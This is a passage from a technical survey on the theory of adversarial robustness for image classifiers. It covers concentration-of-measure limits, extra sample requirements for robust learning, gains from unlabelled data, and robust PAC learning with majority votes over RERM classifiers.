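At ε = 2L, this is 83%. If we scale the images to a typical length of √k, 2L is a small perturbation whenever k is large and L is not. Any change in the classifier's own output counts under the theorem.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the smoothness of a generator with k = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. They concluded that, for any classifier, perturbations of at most a tenth of the typical image length can change the labels of a quarter of the images. This limit is loose, since the corresponding figure for the adversarially trained network they tested was 0.2% of the image length, which is 50 times smaller. The theorem therefore explains little of that network's fragility.

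Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the generator and work with the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability density of a class is nowhere more than M times that of the uniform distribution, and that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half the cube. For a random member of the class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it or some point within a Euclidean distance ε is then at least

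1 − M · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a uniform class, M = 1, and an opponent succeeds more than 99% of the time at ε = 1, even though the cube's diameter in 3,072 dimensions is about 55. An opponent who may replace any 128 of the 3,072 values also succeeds more than 99% of the time. The limit is again weak under ℓ∞ perturbations. If the boundary is at 0.5 on one coordinate, an opponent with a radius of 0.03 can push only about 6% of the points in the cube across it.

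The weak point of this theorem is its dependence on M. At ε = 2, the theorem guarantees nothing once M exceeds about 3.6 million, and trimming the range of every pixel value by 1% raises M above 10^13. But the trimmed class is hardly any safer, because shrinking the cube by 1% around its centre moves no image by more than 0.28. A robust classifier may therefore not exist even when the theorem doesn't apply.

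### Two results about the same cube

The limit of 48 flips on the average distance to an error assumes an error rate of 1%, so it does not apply to the classifier from the volume argument, which withstands 50 flips on nearly every random string of 1,000 bits. That classifier mislabels an unperturbed random string only if the string lies within 50 flips of the list S, which has a probability below 2^−200. At an error rate of 2^−200, McDiarmid's inequality allows an average distance of about 263 flips.

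The theorem for perfect classifiers, adapted to bit strings, would not apply either, because the "random" label covers nearly the whole cube instead of at most half, and the class S is at least 2^500 times denser than the uniform distribution.

Mahloujifar and colleagues show more generally that, in the spaces they study, if the error rate shrinks more slowly than exponentially in the dimension d, nearly all examples lie within a vanishing fraction of the diameter from an error. A maximally robust classifier is still possible in these spaces, but its error rate on unperturbed examples must be exponentially small. No test set could confirm an error rate of 2^−200, and the networks trained on the spheres were not robust even though they made no errors on 20 million points.

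### Measuring concentration in images

Whether this applies to photographs depends on how concentrated their distribution is. Gilmer and colleagues made a first estimate on MNIST. They found a half-space that contained 1% of the images and was an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from an image. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than they had to be.

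In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a general method that aims to find, among all regions containing at least a given share of the images, the one that grows least when expanded to include every point within ε of it. If even the best region grows to cover nearly all the images, no classifier that misclassifies that share of them can be robust. They searched regions of simple shape, such as everything outside a collection of boxes, and measured the best one on separate test images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their best region grew from 5.94% of the images to 18.13%.

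Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead and found one that grew only from 5.22% to 6.28%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, they reduced the expanded region from 7.24% to 1.75%. They also tested both methods on Gaussian data for which the true value was 84.13%. Half-spaces gave 84.18%, while the older method found no region that grew to less than 100%. Since each search covers only some of the possible regions, the true minimum could be lower. These results are strong evidence that concentration alone does not force classifiers to be fragile on these datasets.

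Finding an error region with the right properties is much weaker evidence that a useful robust classifier exists. The region could be the darkest 5% of photographs. An opponent who can shift each pixel by 8/255 changes the average brightness by at most 0.031, so only images that are already nearly as dark can be moved into the region. A classifier with this error region would be wrong on every photograph in that region and right on all others. Building it would require knowing the true label of every other possible image, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be learnable.

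The method also ignores labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* points out that relabelling all the images would not change the estimate. For two Gaussian classes, the best error region is far from the boundary between them, at the far end of one class, where any sensible classifier would be right. If the search is limited to regions where people are about as unsure of the labels as they are for images that leading models get wrong, the estimated limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 is much lower. That limit is more realistic for models like current ones, but a better model might make different errors.

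High dimension alone does not explain why some data allow no robust classifier. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. If the blocks are b pixels wide, all Euclidean distances grow by a factor of b, and they proved that the best achievable robustness does too. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to attack on the larger images, which must be a failure of training. CIFAR-10 images were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely.

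*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports a similar mismatch for photographs at several resolutions. As resolution rises, each class occupies an exponentially smaller share of the space, which undermines the assumptions of most concentration theorems. Attacks still become easier, and the cause is still unknown. Zhao also doubts that the theorem about spheres alone explains practical adversarial examples.

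### The argument from human vision

People mislabel some photographs. If natural images were as concentrated as a Gaussian, nearly every photograph would therefore be a small change away from one that people mislabel, which does not seem to be true. Bubeck and colleagues infer that any generator of the kind Fawzi and colleagues describe would need a very large L to fit real images. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many inputs, because its images would fool people too. Their own generator, with 100 inputs, does not conflict with robust human vision, because its limit still allows large perturbations.

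The argument is persuasive but incomplete. Attacks on neural networks follow gradients, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system, so there may be small changes to images that would fool people but that no one has found.

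## How many examples particular distributions require

Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it can take more examples than finding an ordinary accurate one. Depending on the distribution, the increase ranges from none to a factor exponential in d.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples robust classification requires for a pair of Gaussian classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yμ plus noise. The learner does not know μ, a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d. The noise in each coordinate is independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Positive examples therefore cluster around μ and negative examples around −μ.

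A natural learner multiplies each input by its label, which turns every example into a noisy copy of μ, and then averages the copies:

w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m) / m.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for the linear classifier with weights w to have a standard error of at most 1%.

The classifier withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of an example only if its score on that example exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Errors in different weights mostly cancel in the score, so a typical score stays close to ⟨μ, μ⟩ = d, but they do not cancel in ‖w‖₁ because it sums absolute values. Each weight's error has standard deviation σ/√m and an average size of about 0.8σ/√m. Together, the errors can increase ‖w‖₁, which would otherwise be at most d, by as much as about 0.8dσ/√m.

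For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, and let every coordinate of μ be 1. A learner who knew μ would get a typical score of 10,000, which the opponent could lower by only 5,000, so a robust classifier exists. With one example, the average classifier still has a typical score of about 10,000, and its standard classification error is about one in a billion. But the opponent can now lower the score by about 16,500.

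| Examples | Error in each weight | Typical score | Opponent's reach, ε‖w‖₁ | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 16,500 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 9,000 | about 12% |
| 16 | 1 | 10,000 | 5,800 | below one in a billion |

In general, the opponent's reach stays below the typical score if ε(d + 0.8dσ/√m) < d, which holds once m exceeds 0.64ε²σ²/(1 − ε)². If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the required number of examples grows in proportion to ε²√d. In Schmidt and colleagues' formal version, 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, provided that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range of ε, one example is enough.

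They also proved that no other learner can do much better, whatever classifiers it uses and however long it computes. The proof draws μ at random from a standard Gaussian, which gives it a length of about √d, and then proceeds as follows:

1. After m examples, the best estimate of μ is the average w multiplied by m/(σ² + m). Call this estimate v.
2. Given the training examples, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred at v, and a new negative example follows one of the same shape centred at −v.
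3. If every coordinate of v is at most ε in size, the opponent can subtract v from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier is wrong half the time.

A typical coordinate of v has size √(m/(σ² + m)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. From this, Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the average robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

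m ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d).

When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), this lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant and a factor of ln d. The opponent in this proof doesn't need to know the classifier, because the same two shifts work against any classifier a learner could build from those examples.

The theorem describes how the number of examples required grows, but its constants are too loose for the example in the table. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.05 examples there, which rules out nothing, and the table shows only that averaging fails with one example. If σ is a tenth of d^(1/4) and ε = 0.5, the formula rules out learning from a single example only when d reaches about 5 billion.

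Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, dropped the restrictions on σ and ε and allowed other norms and correlated noise. With independent noise and ℓ∞ perturbations, the best robust classifier's weights are the coordinates of μ, each moved towards 0 by ε, stopping at 0. If the resulting vector has length L, the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−L/σ), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability.

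In an example from Dan and colleagues, σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d. If μ has a single non-zero coordinate equal to 6, the opponent barely shortens it, and some classifier has a tiny robust error. If μ instead has 6/√d in every coordinate, its length is still 6 and the lowest standard error is the same, but the opponent can cancel it completely. Dan and colleagues proved that the gap between a learned classifier's robust error and the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to d/m, multiplied by a factor close to e^(−L²/2σ²), where L is the part of the separation that a classifier can still use. They also proved that no learner can improve on this by much. The dependence on m is the same as in ordinary Gaussian classification, but the opponent increases the number of examples needed by reducing L.

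### Binary inputs

Robustness can require no extra examples when the inputs are binary. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, μ is a list of +1s and −1s, and each coordinate of the input independently equals the matching coordinate of yμ with probability 1/2 + τ. When d = 10,000, one example is enough for a standard classification error of 1% if τ is at least 0.123, meaning that each coordinate matches yμ at least about 62% of the time.

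An opponent can defeat a linear classifier learned from one such example with ε a little above 0.06, because its weights are all +1 or −1, so ‖w‖₁ = 10,000, while its typical score is only about 600. Even a learner who knew μ and used it as the weights would get a typical score of about 2,460 and fail beyond ε = 0.25. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6 beyond 3τ, or about 0.37 here. At smaller radii of the same order as τ, a linear learner again needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

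Rounding each coordinate to −1 if it is negative and to +1 otherwise, before applying the linear classifier, avoids all this. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so rounding recovers the original input exactly. The combined classifier's robust error therefore equals its standard error for every ε below 1, and one example is still enough to learn it.

Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. They replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds, which substantially reduced the number of images needed for robustness. At ε = 0.1, this change alone came close to the best robust accuracy of 2018. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the thresholds made no significant difference.

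In other experiments, they trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images, compared with 87% of unperturbed test images. No published network did better under attack at the time.

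These experiments suggest that a shortage of data was part of the problem, but they do not show that photographs follow the √d law. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have much less noise than their Gaussian model. A learner might also know something about the task in advance, whereas their lower bound averages over all directions of μ.

### The logarithm of the number of tasks

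Bubeck and colleagues gave an upper limit on the number of examples needed, which applies to many kinds of task. Suppose the task is known to belong to a family in which every task has a robust classifier. Choosing one such classifier for each task gives a list of K candidates. RERM then picks the candidate with the fewest robust errors on the training examples.

The proof is short when the right candidate has zero robust error:

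1. Consider a candidate with robust error above α. The probability that it makes no robust error on m independent examples is at most (1 − α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm).
2. There are at most K such candidates, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most K·e^(−αm).
3. This is at most δ once m is at least (ln K + ln(1/δ))/α.
4. The right candidate always survives, so RERM finds a candidate with no robust errors on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error on new examples is at most α.

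Bubeck and colleagues show that if the right candidate has robust error η instead of zero, on the order of (η + α)/α² · ln K examples are enough to achieve robust error within α of η.

The dimension affects the bound only through the logarithm of K. Bubeck and colleagues note that the hard Gaussian problem is essentially a family of 2^d tasks, so the number of examples in the bound is proportional to d. With d = 10,000 and α = δ = 0.01, the bound is about 694,000 examples for a family of exactly 2^d tasks with zero robust error. Averaging needs far fewer examples in that model, but it relies on the shape of the two classes, while the general argument uses only the size of the family.

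The argument also does not account for computing time. No computer could try all 2^10,000 candidates, and the paper's main theorem, which concerns statistical query algorithms, is based on this gap between the data and the computation required.

Many families are infinite, for example because μ can vary continuously. In that case we can choose a finite set of representative tasks such that every task in the family is close to one of them. The smallest number of representatives that works is the covering number, and it takes the place of K. Bubeck and colleagues count two tasks as close if one becomes the other through two kinds of change:

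- Moving a small share of the probability anywhere. If the share is α, the robust error of any classifier rises by at most α.
- Moving all the probability a short distance. If no point moves farther than s, a classifier that was robust at radius ε is still robust at radius ε − s.

They apply this to generative models, which are neural networks that turn random Gaussian numbers into inputs such as images. Suppose the generator for each class has W weights between −B and B, arranged in ℓ layers of at most d units. An error in one weight can grow by a factor of up to dB in each layer, so the representatives need a grid of weights whose spacing shrinks exponentially with ℓ. Taking the logarithm of the number of grid points gives a bound on the order of

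W · ℓ · ln(dB/α).

The number of examples therefore grows roughly with the size of the generator, not exponentially with the dimension. This is still a weak guarantee for photographs. A generator with a million weights, ten layers, up to 3,072 units per layer and B = 1 gives a logarithm of about 130 million. Dividing by α = 0.01 gives about 13 billion images, not counting a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

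An infinite family may also have no useful covering number. Guarantees that hold for every distribution depend instead on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers.

### Unlabelled examples in place of labelled ones

In the Gaussian model, most of the examples don't need labels. Three groups discovered this independently in 2019. The idea rests on an inequality that holds for any classifier h:

robust error ≤ standard error + P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ].

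If h is wrong somewhere in the perturbation set, either it is wrong at x or its output changes within the set. How often the output changes, called instability, doesn't depend on the labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabeled inputs. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this split in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. For the CIFAR-10 network with 87% standard accuracy and 47% robust accuracy, instability accounts for 40 of the 53 percentage points of robust error.

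Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on the guessed labels. In the example with d = 10,000, the classifier trained on one labelled example is wrong on about one input in a billion, so its guesses for 16 more inputs are almost certainly right. Averaging those inputs gives a classifier as robust as the one in the table's last row.

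The guesses can be much worse than this. If a third of them are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, and the average still points towards μ but is only a third as long. The length doesn't affect a linear classifier's output, and the noise still shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Carmon and colleagues proved a theorem based on this for problems where ordinary learning needs m₀ labelled examples to reach an average error of at most 1/3. Without unlabelled inputs, 4m₀ε²√(d/m₀) labelled examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. With self-training, m₀ labelled examples and 288m₀ε²√(d/m₀) unlabelled inputs are enough. The number of inputs rises by a factor of 72, but the number of labels no longer depends on ε.

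Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result with one labelled example and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to ε²√d. Zhai and colleagues also need only one label, but their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. That direction is close to either μ or −μ, and the method uses the labelled example to choose between them. This method needs a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d, which is more than self-training uses.

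The effect also appears in photographs. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with those images alone, 54.1% after adding 32,000 unlabelled ones, and 55.5% when the added images had their true labels. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. In both cases, unlabelled images gave more than 90% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

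Carmon and colleagues instead kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier network trained on CIFAR-10 with a similar method. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 0% under attack, so the extra data helped only with robust training. About 100,000 extra images gave half the gain.

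Carmon and colleagues selected these images with a separate classifier trained using CIFAR-10's labels, because most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten categories. In their Gaussian analysis, if only half the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many inputs in total. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half the added images were random. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports that unlabelled images from other sources also help, and describes settings where they help more than images from the original source.

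### Tasks that need exponentially many examples

In the Gaussian model, robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by at most about √d. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether larger gaps were possible, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives an exponential one. It uses the earlier tasks in which a single small coordinate reveals the label. Each of an input's first d − 1 coordinates is randomly +1 or −1. A function φ assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations, and the last coordinate equals the label multiplied by a small number s.

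The perfect robust classifier ignores the last coordinate, rounds the others to −1 or +1, and looks up the label in φ. This works for any perturbation of length below 1.

Learning φ is the difficult part. Suppose the opponent always sets the last coordinate to 0, which takes a perturbation of length s. The learner then has only the first d − 1 coordinates to go on. If φ is a random function, the labels of the combinations in the training set give no information about any other combination, so on those the learner can only guess. After m examples it has seen at most m of the 2^(d−1) combinations, and its average robust error is therefore at least

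1/2 − m/2^d.

With 50,000 examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep the robust error above 49%. Using unlabelled inputs would not reduce the total number of inputs needed, because the last coordinate of every input already gives its label. A learner could therefore do without labels, but it would still need exponentially many inputs.

This result is consistent with the logarithmic bound. There is one task for each function φ, and there are 2^(2^(d−1)) such functions. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 2^(d−1), so RERM needs a number of examples proportional to 2^(d−1), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Bubeck and colleagues' conclusion that a modest number of examples is enough holds for families of at most exponential size, and the size of this family is doubly exponential. The result for generative models does not help here either, because a generator for a random φ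 must in effect store a table with 2^(d−1) entries and so needs an enormous number of weights.

The number of training examples required cannot grow much faster than this when inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and some classifier has zero robust error at an ℓ∞ radius of ε. Any two possible inputs with different labels must then be more than about 2ε apart. The cube can be divided into about (1/ε)^d boxes with sides of length ε. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, a new input has at least a 99% chance of sharing a box with one of the examples. If it does, the nearest training example has the right label, even after any perturbation of the input smaller than ε/2.

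### Which case photographs resemble

In practice, the question is whether photographs are more like a small family of tasks or a random table. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports experiments on networks whose output never changes faster than their input, which gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised this certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Longer training on the same images helped much less.

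The networks could fit the training images robustly, even at much larger radii, so they were not the obstacle. One architecture reached 93.2% standard accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another, but no setting did well on both measures.

Another experiment tested whether the images have a counterpart to the small coordinate that reveals the label. Principal component analysis replaces the 3,072 pixel values with 3,072 new coordinates, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The table shows test accuracy for networks trained on only some of these coordinates.

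| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

An ordinary network classifies 85% of images correctly using only the components after the first 512, even though these vary so little that an opponent can overwrite them. CIFAR-10 therefore contains information that helps accuracy but not robustness, as the constructed task does. Adding the 16 largest components makes the two more alike, because networks can fit these components robustly on the training images but do much worse on new images.

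But the resemblance is only partial. The first 512 components give nearly the same certified accuracy as the whole image, so the middle components, unlike a random φ, contain information that is both robust and learnable from 50,000 examples.

The effect of more data also suggests that photographs are far from the worst case. As the dataset grows, distances between neighbouring CIFAR-10 images shrink at the rate expected of data with about 28 dimensions. Even at that dimension, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10^31 images to have a neighbour within a distance of about 1. The best network cited in the paper, however, reached 78.1% certified accuracy after training with a million extra images from a generative model. The million understates the data involved, because a model trained on 940 million images had filtered the generated ones.

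## How many examples suffice for any distribution

The Gaussian and binary models assume a particular form for the data distribution, but a PAC guarantee must hold for every distribution. The 2026 results on robust PAC learning obtain such a guarantee by taking a vote among many classifiers, because robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) alone can fail.

### Why the classical theory does not transfer

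The classical theory relies on the fact that if a class H has finite VC dimension V and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every classifier in H makes mistakes at nearly the same rate on the training examples as on new ones. A learner can therefore safely pick the classifier with the fewest training mistakes.

The same reasoning works for robust errors if V is replaced by another dimension, the largest number of examples on which members of H can succeed or fail robustly in every combination. In ordinary learning this dimension equals V, because a mistake on (x, y) means that x gets the wrong label. But a robust error can come from any point in U(x), and Montasser and colleagues showed that the dimension for robust errors can be arbitrarily large even when V = 1.

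A small case of their construction uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both labeled +1, whose perturbation sets U(x₁) and U(x₂) do not overlap. U(x₁) contains two further points, a and a′, and U(x₂) contains two more, b and b′. Each of the four classifiers in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at the points listed for it in the table.

| Classifier | Points it labels −1 | Robust error at x₁ | Robust error at x₂ |
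|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | none | no | no |
| h₂ | a | yes | no |
| h₃ | b | no | yes |
| h₄ | a′ and b′ | yes | yes |

All four combinations of robust errors occur, yet V is only 1 because no two classifiers label the same point −1. To label two points in every way, a class needs one classifier that labels both points −1 and another that labels only the first −1, so two classifiers would have to label the first point −1.

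The same construction works for any number n of inputs. It gives 2^n classifiers, each with a set of bad points that it shares with no other. Together, the classifiers produce all 2^n combinations of robust errors, while V stays at 1.

### Why every proper learner can fail

Now take 300 such inputs and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly 100 of them. The data are spread evenly over 200 of the 300 inputs. One classifier in the class fails on exactly the other 100, so it has zero robust error. The learner knows the class but not which 200 inputs can occur.

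After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 inputs. Every member of the class fails on 100 inputs, so a proper learner, which must choose a member of the class, can do no better than choose one that fails only on unseen inputs. At least 200 inputs are unseen, and at least half of them can occur in the data. On average, then, at least 50 of the 100 failures are on inputs that can occur, which gives a robust error of at least 50/200, or 25%. This bound applies to RERM and every other proper learner, however much computation they use.

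For 3m inputs and m examples, Montasser and colleagues proved that for every proper learner there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A larger sample would solve that task, since the learner would eventually see every input that can occur. To rule out every sample size with a single class, they combined infinitely many of these classes, one for each m, on separate inputs, and made the classifiers built for one set of inputs fail on all the others. The combined class still has V = 1, but no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner on every distribution.

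The construction needs perturbation sets whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because many classifiers must each have a private bad point in the same set. If U(x) never contains more than k points, RERM succeeds with on the order of V·log k/α examples, up to further logarithms, a bound that Montasser credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. An 8-bit CIFAR-10 image has at most 17^3,072 versions within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, so log₂ k is about 12,600. RERM may therefore need far more examples than necessary on digital images, but the theory does not rule it out.

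A learner can avoid this problem if it is allowed to output a classifier outside the class. Since different classifiers never share a bad point, a majority vote among any three of them gives every point at least two votes for +1. The vote is therefore right everywhere, even though each of the three may have a robust error of 25%.

### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues proved that a suitable vote works for every class with finite V and every perturbation set. Their learner has four stages:

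1. Run RERM on every group of about V training examples and list the resulting classifiers.
2. Replace each training example with all its perturbed versions, keeping the original label. There may be infinitely many, but if every classifier on the list gives two versions the same label, the learner needs only one of them.
3. Give each version a weight, and pick a listed classifier that is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. Then raise the weight of the versions it got wrong and repeat. This is called boosting, and after enough rounds a majority vote of the chosen classifiers is right on every version.
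4. Keep only a small random selection of the chosen classifiers, large enough that the vote is still right on every version.

Stage 4 keeps on the order of V* classifiers, where V*, the dual VC dimension, is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. Thresholds on a line have V* = 1, because the lower of two thresholds never labels an input negative when the higher one labels it positive, so one of the four combinations is missing.

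The final vote makes no robust errors on the training examples. It also depends on only about V·V* of them, since each classifier in the vote was learned from about V examples. A classifier determined by a few examples is unlikely to fit all the others by chance, so it should also do well on new ones. This argument gives a sample size on the order of V·V*/α, up to logarithmic factors.

For linear classifiers, V* is at most proportional to V. In general it can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, and some classes reach that limit. With V = 20, V* can be about 2.1 million and V·V* about 42 million. The amount of computation is far larger, with about m^V calls to RERM and m^(V·V*) further steps. Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their learner might not be practical. They asked whether the dependence on V could be linear, and suggested trying other voting methods, such as bagging.

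### Votes over random subsamples

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learner on many random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging RERMs is enough. He draws each subsample with replacement, so an example can appear in it more than once. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same for subsamples that keep each example with probability 1/2. In the realizable setting, both methods need only on the order of

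(V + log(1/δ))/α

examples, whatever the perturbation set. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every perturbation set, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

The vote helps because the opponent must find one point where half the classifiers fail together, instead of a point where only one classifier fails.

To make this precise, Montasser defines φ(x), for each input x, as the point in U(x) that RERM is most likely to get wrong, averaged over the training sets it might have received. Because φ(x) depends on the distribution but not on any particular training set, we can treat it as the input and ignore the opponent. RERM makes no mistakes at φ(x) for the examples it trained on, and replacing x with φ(x) cannot increase the VC dimension. Ordinary theory then shows that, on average, the share of RERMs that fail at φ(x) is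 small. Few inputs can therefore have a point where half of the RERMs fail.

### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable setting is elementary. It starts with m training examples on which some classifier in H has no robust errors. For each of the 2^m subsets A of these examples, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns when trained on A.

Now remove example i and hold a vote among the 2^(m−1) classifiers whose subsets do not contain it. If some point in U(xᵢ) makes this vote wrong, count a mistake and call the point zᵢ. Do this for each example in turn, and let q be the number of mistakes. The proof shows that q is at most 60V, however large m is:

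1. For each mistake, at least half of the voting classifiers are wrong at zᵢ. That is at least 2^(m−2) classifiers, or a quarter of all 2^m. So the average h_A is wrong at q/4 or more of the points zᵢ.
2. At least 1/16 of the classifiers are then wrong at q/5 or more of these points. If fewer were, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.
3. A class with VC dimension V can label q points in at most (eq/V)^V ways when q is at least V, by a result known as Sauer's lemma. So some single pattern of errors, with at least q/5 errors in it, comes from at least 2^m/(16·(eq/V)^V) different subsets.
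4. RERM is right on the whole of U(xᵢ) for every example it trains on. If h_A is wrong at zᵢ, then A must have left out example i. All the subsets behind the pattern in step 3 therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do that.
5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/V)^V.

The left side of the last inequality grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. With V = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it fails for every V when q reaches 60V.

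The count does not depend on the size of the perturbation set. It uses only the facts that an error at zᵢ shows that an example is missing, and that a class with small V produces too few different error patterns for many examples to be missing in this way.

In a random sample, a vote trained on m − 1 examples has the same average robust error on the removed example as on a new one. This average is therefore at most 60V/m. For linear classifiers with 1,000 weights, six million examples are enough to guarantee an average robust error of at most 1%.

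A bound on the average error still allows an occasional very bad result. To get a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri take each t between about m/4 and m − 1, compute one vote from the first t examples, and then take a majority of these votes. An opponent who defeats the final majority at some point must defeat at least half the votes there, so the robust error of the final majority is at most twice the average robust error of the votes. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, this average is at most a constant times (V + log(1/δ))/m.

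The same argument shows which classes do have proper robust learners. In some classes, a single classifier can replace a majority vote. A majority vote among thresholds on a line, for example, is itself a threshold, the median. More generally, suppose there is a k such that, for any collection of classifiers in H, some member of H matches their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with the majority. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner then needs on the order of (kV·log k + log(1/δ))/α examples. The class that no proper learner can robustly learn has no such k.

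### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may make errors on examples it trained on, so an error at zᵢ no longer proves that example i was left out of training. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare how often h_A fails on the examples used to train it and on the rest. On its training examples, h_A does at least as well as the best classifier in H for the whole sample. It does worse on the rest, but the total difference is at most on the order of √(Vm). Dividing by m gives an excess error of about √(V/m), which falls to α once m is on the order of V/α².

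A vote with a cutoff of one half would guarantee only about twice the best robust error by this argument, since an opponent needs just half the classifiers to fail. The learner instead records the share of classifiers that vote for each label and uses a separate third of the examples to choose the best cutoff.

If the best classifier in H has robust error η, the number of examples needed is on the order of

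(η + α)/α² · (V + log(1/δ)).

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for a finite list of K candidates, with V in place of ln K. It is never more than a constant times (V + log(1/δ))/α², and is much smaller when η is small. With η = 5% and α = 1%, the factor in front is 600 instead of 10,000. The rate is the best possible up to a constant and matches the rate for ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic bound is slightly weaker because it multiplies V by an extra log² m.

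### The computational price

The full vote in the counting proof has 2^m members, or about 10^30 for 100 examples. A random selection of them is enough, but it has to reproduce the full vote at every possible input, because the opponent will look for an input where it doesn't. Montasser proves that on the order of V* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM suffice. These calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas the boosting in the 2019 learner must run one round at a time.

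Since V* can be exponential in V, this number can still be very large. In ordinary learning, a majority vote among just three classifiers, each with the fewest mistakes on its own sample, achieves the optimal sample size. Montasser proved that robust learning can require many more calls. For every V and every number of examples, he constructs tasks with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than V* calls to RERM, however it combines the answers, has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

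The idea is easiest to see when V = 1 and V* = 3. The class contains a huge number of classifiers. At each perturbed input, all of them agree except for at most one dissenter, and the correct label is the one that the rest give. Every classifier except the target dissents on some of the perturbed inputs. Suppose a learner makes two calls and receives f₁ and f₂. The opponent can then choose between inputs such as these:

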